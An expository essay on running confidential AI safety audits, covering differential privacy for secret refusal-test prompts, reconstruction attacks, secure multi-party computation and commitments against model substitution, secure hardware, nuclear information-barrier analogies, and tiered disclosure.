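Random noise can hide the effect of a single prompt. Differential privacy, the standard way to measure this protection, comes from a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, which they later revised as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Let *M* be the procedure that turns a set of prompts into a published result. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one prompt and any collection *S* of possible results,

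Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Here exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with one set as with the other.

The evaluator can achieve this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. Replacing one prompt changes the total by at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues prove that noise of scale 1/ε is then enough. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, and the probability density of a noise value *y* is proportional to exp(−|*y*|/2).

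In the developer's probe, the true total is 999 if the suspected request is in the test and 1,000 if it is not. If the evaluator publishes 998, the noise must have been −1 in the first case and −2 in the second. The relative probabilities of these values are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so 998 is 1.65 times as likely if the request is in the test. A developer who had thought the chance that it was included was 50% should now put it at 62%.

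The published total is still useful, because it will be within 6 of the true total 95% of the time. The evaluator should allow for the noise when setting the pass mark. A model that refused 949 prompts would have a 30% chance of reaching 950 after noise, but only a 1.5% chance of reaching 956. A model that refused 962 would reach 956 about 97.5% of the time. Announcing only whether the noisy total passed causes no further privacy loss.

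Neither the developer nor the evaluator should choose the noise alone. A developer who chose it might turn a fail into a pass, and an evaluator who knew the noise could subtract it. The test program could generate the noise by combining secret random numbers from both.

### A budget for repeated audits

Repeated audits weaken the protection because a developer can average out the noise. The ε values add up under the basic composition rule that Dwork and colleagues prove, so twenty audits with ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of at most 10. At ε = 10, the published results can be up to about 22,000 times as likely under one set as under the other. In the worst case, a developer who initially gave each set a 50% chance could become 99.995% certain which one it was.

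That is an upper limit, and this probe would do less well. After one submission, the developer's best guess about whether the request is in the test is right about 61% of the time. After twenty, it is right about 85% of the time, which is still more than most evaluators would want to accept.

The evaluator can set a total budget and stop when the next audit would exceed it. The limit holds even if the developer chooses each submission after seeing the previous result. The size of the budget is partly a judgement. A 2023 draft guide from the US standards agency NIST reports a consensus that an ε of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases, while the effect of larger values depends heavily on the situation. NIST published the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues, in 2025.

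A budget of 1 would cover two audits at ε = 0.5. Spreading it over twenty audits would require noise of scale 20 in each, and 5% of the totals would then be wrong by more than 60, which is too imprecise to tell 962 refusals from 950. Retiring the prompts after two audits and writing new ones would usually be better.

All audits that use the same prompts share one privacy budget, whoever runs them. If a regulator and a nonprofit each audit with the same prompts at ε = 0.5, their combined ε is 1. Protection is also weaker for groups of similar prompts. If ten prompts are rewordings of the same dangerous request, the limit for the group in a single audit at ε = 0.5 is ε = 5, so changing all ten could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 148.

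### Too many accurate answers

Adding noise to an evaluator's answers does not protect a secret dataset if the evaluator answers enough questions too accurately. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that an attacker can use such answers to reconstruct most of the dataset.

Suppose an outsider can pick any group of the 1,000 prompts by number and learn how many the model refused, with an error of up to 50. She asks about every possible group, then finds a list of 1,000 individual results that fits all the answers to within 50. This list must be right for at least 800 prompts.

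This is because a list with more than 200 mistakes must have at least 101 in the same direction, such as prompts marked "answered" that the model actually refused. The outsider asked about that exact group at some point, and the list's total for it differs from the true total by at least 101. The true total is within 50 of the published answer, and the list's total must be too if the list fits, so the two totals can differ by at most 100. A list with more than 200 mistakes therefore cannot fit.

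Asking about every group would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, which is impossible. The paper's other attack is practical. The number of random groups it needs is roughly proportional to the number of prompts, but the errors must be well below the square root of the number of prompts (about 32 for 1,000 prompts), as Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (2020). The attacker treats each answer as an equation with a small error, uses a standard optimisation method to find values between 0 and 1 that fit them all, and rounds each value to 0 or 1.

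Noise of scale 2 is far below 32, so it would not protect the results from someone who received thousands of such totals. In one set of simulations with noisy answers about 100 records, *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports average accuracy above 95% after 1,150 questions and above 99% after 2,050. It also describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical questions without exposing individuals.

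Not every published statistic reveals the data behind it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same set of statistics. For example, a single total of 962 fits about 10⁶⁹ different patterns of refusals. The danger comes from publishing many overlapping totals.

Blocking reconstruction does not guarantee privacy either. An evaluator could answer every question by scaling up the results from one random half of the prompts. An attacker could never learn the results for the other half, but might learn every result for the half that was used.

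### Protecting prompts does not protect weights

Differential privacy protects only the unit that the parties choose, which in the refusal test is one prompt. The noise hides whether the evaluator replaced a single prompt, but not which model was tested. If one model refuses 962 prompts and another refuses 500, they are still easy to tell apart after noise of scale 2 is added.

If the parties made the whole model the protected unit, the audit's result would have to be almost equally likely for every possible model, so it would reveal almost nothing about whether the audited model was safe.

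Protecting training records does not protect the weights. Even if a lender trained its credit model with differential privacy, a rival could calculate the weights from a few exact scores. The lender therefore also has to limit how many scores it gives out and how precise they are.

### Attacking the audit before release

The calculations above assume that the evaluator has listed all the information that leaks. Before publishing, the parties can test this assumption by hiring a team to attack a trial run of the audit.

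For example, they could prepare two models that each refuse 962 prompts but fail on different ones. They would pick one at random, audit it and give the team everything that outsiders would receive, including timings, file sizes, error messages and earlier results. If the audit reveals only the total, the team can only guess which model was audited. Over 100 trials, a guessing team would be right 60 or more times only about 3% of the time, so 70 correct answers would be strong evidence of a leak.

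The parties should repeat the exercise from the developer's side with two sets of prompts that produce the same total. They should use invented secrets, so that a successful attack does no harm. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the team may have missed something that a better-funded attacker would find.

### Computing on secret shares

The evaluator and developer still need a way to run the model on the prompts without showing each other their secrets. One option is secure multi-party computation, in which each side splits its data into shares and distributes them among several computers run by different organisations.

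Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 101. The developer splits the number 7 into shares of 20, 60 and 28, which add up to 108, or 7 after wrapping. The evaluator splits 5 into 50, 40 and 16. Each computer adds the two shares it has received, giving 70, 100 and 44. These add up to 214, or 12 after wrapping, which is 7 + 5. No computer receives either original number. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

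*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that audits models through joint computation. It hides the training data, the model and the customer's input, except for what the audit's result reveals about them. Arc runs only audit functions from an approved list, and only on predictions that the model actually made. If someone sabotages an audit, the protocol can identify a party responsible.

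Arc also prevents a developer from substituting a safer model for the audit. The developer must commit to its weights when it first uses the model. During the audit, the computers pick a random number and use it to combine the shared weights into a single value. With weights of 2 and 5 and a random number of 3, the value is 2 × 3 + 5 × 3² = 51. The developer must prove that the weights in its commitment give the same value. Different weights would almost certainly give a different value, because the real system uses enormous numbers. A random mask added to the value stops it from revealing anything about the weights.

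This check takes much less time than recalculating a hash inside the joint computation. In tests with three computers that all followed the rules, one pass through the training data took 123 minutes for a small digit-reading network. Arc's checks added 1.3 minutes, compared with 2.9 hours for a hash-based method. The largest model was a version of BERT, an older language model, with 85 million parameters. Training it on 2,500 examples would take an estimated 5.4 days, including 11 minutes for Arc's checks.

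Protection against computers that break the rules costs more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training an eight-layer image network with this protection could require 5 petabytes of communication, costing $450,000 in network fees. Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it, but Llama 4 Maverick, the model FlashProve covered, is about 4,700 times as large as the biggest model in the Arc tests.

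### Choosing a mechanism

The main options compare as follows.

| Mechanism | What could leak | Whom the parties must trust | Cost | Demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The result, and secrets that escape through the prover's software; the developer sees the prompts | The proof system and the people who wrote its software | About 72 times normal GPU time with FlashProve | 400 billion parameters |
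| Joint computation | The result; all the secrets, if too many of the organisations collude | Enough of the organisations running the computers | Days to train a small language model | 85 million parameters |
| Secure hardware | The result and some traffic patterns; all the secrets, if someone breaks the chip's protection | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | About 1% to 3% extra with good settings | 229 billion parameters |
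| Human auditor | Anything the auditor sees | The auditor and her employer | Weeks of expert work | Any model the developer lets her study |

Secure hardware is probably the best choice for the refusal test at present. Joint computation is too slow for a large chatbot, and a zero-knowledge proof would require showing the prompts to the developer, so they couldn't be reused. That is reasonable if prompts are quick to write, but wasteful if each takes an expert several hours.

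The hardware should be in a building that neither side controls alone. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that attestations are unlikely to be enough by themselves if a government-backed adversary controls the data centre. It also notes that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The parties can combine mechanisms. Secure hardware could run the refusal test, and the developer could later use zero-knowledge proofs to show that disputed replies came from the model that passed. An open-ended investigation still needs a human auditor.

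### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. They may need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them learn the design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device does not secretly record the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged it to show green.

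In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify nuclear warheads in which the detectors never record the secret measurement. Inspectors send neutrons through a warhead they already accept as genuine, such as one taken from a deployed missile, and through the object they want to check. The owner secretly loads each detector with a count in advance, so that a genuine warhead brings it to an agreed total.

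For example, suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner preloads that detector with 700 counts and preloads the others to reach the same total, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000. This flat pattern reveals nothing about the warhead's design. Neither does the random variation in the totals, because the preloaded counts vary in the same way as the neutron counts. A fake that let 500 neutrons reach the first detector would bring its total to about 1,200.

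A dishonest owner could load 500 instead of 700, so that the fake also reached 1,000. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object. If the set made for the fake ends up on the genuine warhead, the total is only 800. The owner has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, or about 3% over five rounds.

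Some of this carries over to AI. An evaluator could request ten identical test computers, choose one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. The developer would then keep or destroy the one that had held its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests open designs for sensors, so that anyone can check that the sensors cannot send out more than intended. The parties can also avoid recording secrets. In the refusal test, for example, the program could grade each reply immediately and then delete the text, so that there are no transcripts to steal.

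The comparison with a genuine warhead is less useful for AI models. A hash can easily show that two model files are identical, but there is no reference model for "refuses dangerous requests". A developer can also copy a model and submit only one copy for inspection, which is impossible with a warhead. Finally, the warhead method reveals nothing if the object passes, but if it fails, an unexpected total of 1,200, for example, reveals something about how the two objects differ.

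### When one bit is not enough

The main objection to these designs is that nobody can diagnose or challenge a one-bit result. A developer whose model fails does not know whether the model refused 949 prompts or 200, or whether the problem was confined to one language. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts were realistic. The grading program could also be wrong. If it counted 20 evasive answers as refusals, its total of 962 should have been 942, and the model should have failed.

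The objection is stronger when a model makes decisions about people. Ajarra and Basu criticise fairness audits that produce only a number, because these do not show where a model treats groups differently. They also cite Article 86 of the EU AI Act, on people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. A rejected loan applicant could not learn from a certificate of average fairness why the lender's model turned her down.

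One option is tiered disclosure, in which different people receive different amounts of detail. The public might see only whether the model passed, while the developer also receives a noisy total of refusals for each of ten topics, with 100 prompts per topic. Swapping one prompt for another on the same topic changes only one of the ten totals, so adding noise of scale 2 to each gives an overall privacy loss of ε = 0.5, the same as releasing a single overall total with that noise. The developer could still see that the model refused only about 80 of the 100 prompts on explosives.

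A small panel of experts could read the transcripts of the failures and check the grading. If the developer needs to see some of those prompts to fix the model, the evaluator can retire them. For training data, Arc can similarly identify the individual records that most influenced a decision, or reveal less by reporting only how much each data supplier contributed.

Tiered disclosure is a good answer for developers and regulators, but it gives the public little more than a redacted report does. People outside the panel still have to trust it, and each member is another person who could leak the transcripts. The parties also need to decide before the test who sees what. Otherwise, the developer could agree to release details only when they are flattering.

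A sealed record lets someone challenge a result later. The test program encrypts each prompt, reply and grade, and publishes a commitment to the whole collection. The parties can build this commitment as a tree of hashes, hashing the records in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. For 1,000 records, someone can prove that one reply belongs to the collection by showing it with its salt and ten hashes (about 320 bytes), while the other 999 records stay sealed.

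Arc similarly gives customers a 720-byte receipt with each prediction, tying the prediction to the original model and training data. A customer who later suspects that the decision was unfair can request an audit, and nobody can substitute different data without being detected. Lycklama and colleagues designed it this way because people often recognise a bad decision only long afterwards.

A sealed record shows that nobody changed the evidence after the test, but not that the evidence was good. The prompts may have been too easy, for example. If only the developer holds the key, it can also refuse to open the record in a dispute. To prevent this, the parties could split the key between the developer, the evaluator and a court, so that any two of them can open the record.

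Keeping the record also means giving up the safest feature of the warhead method, which is that nobody stores the secret. The parties could set a date for deleting the record. A later date allows more time to challenge the result, but also more time for thieves to steal the transcripts.
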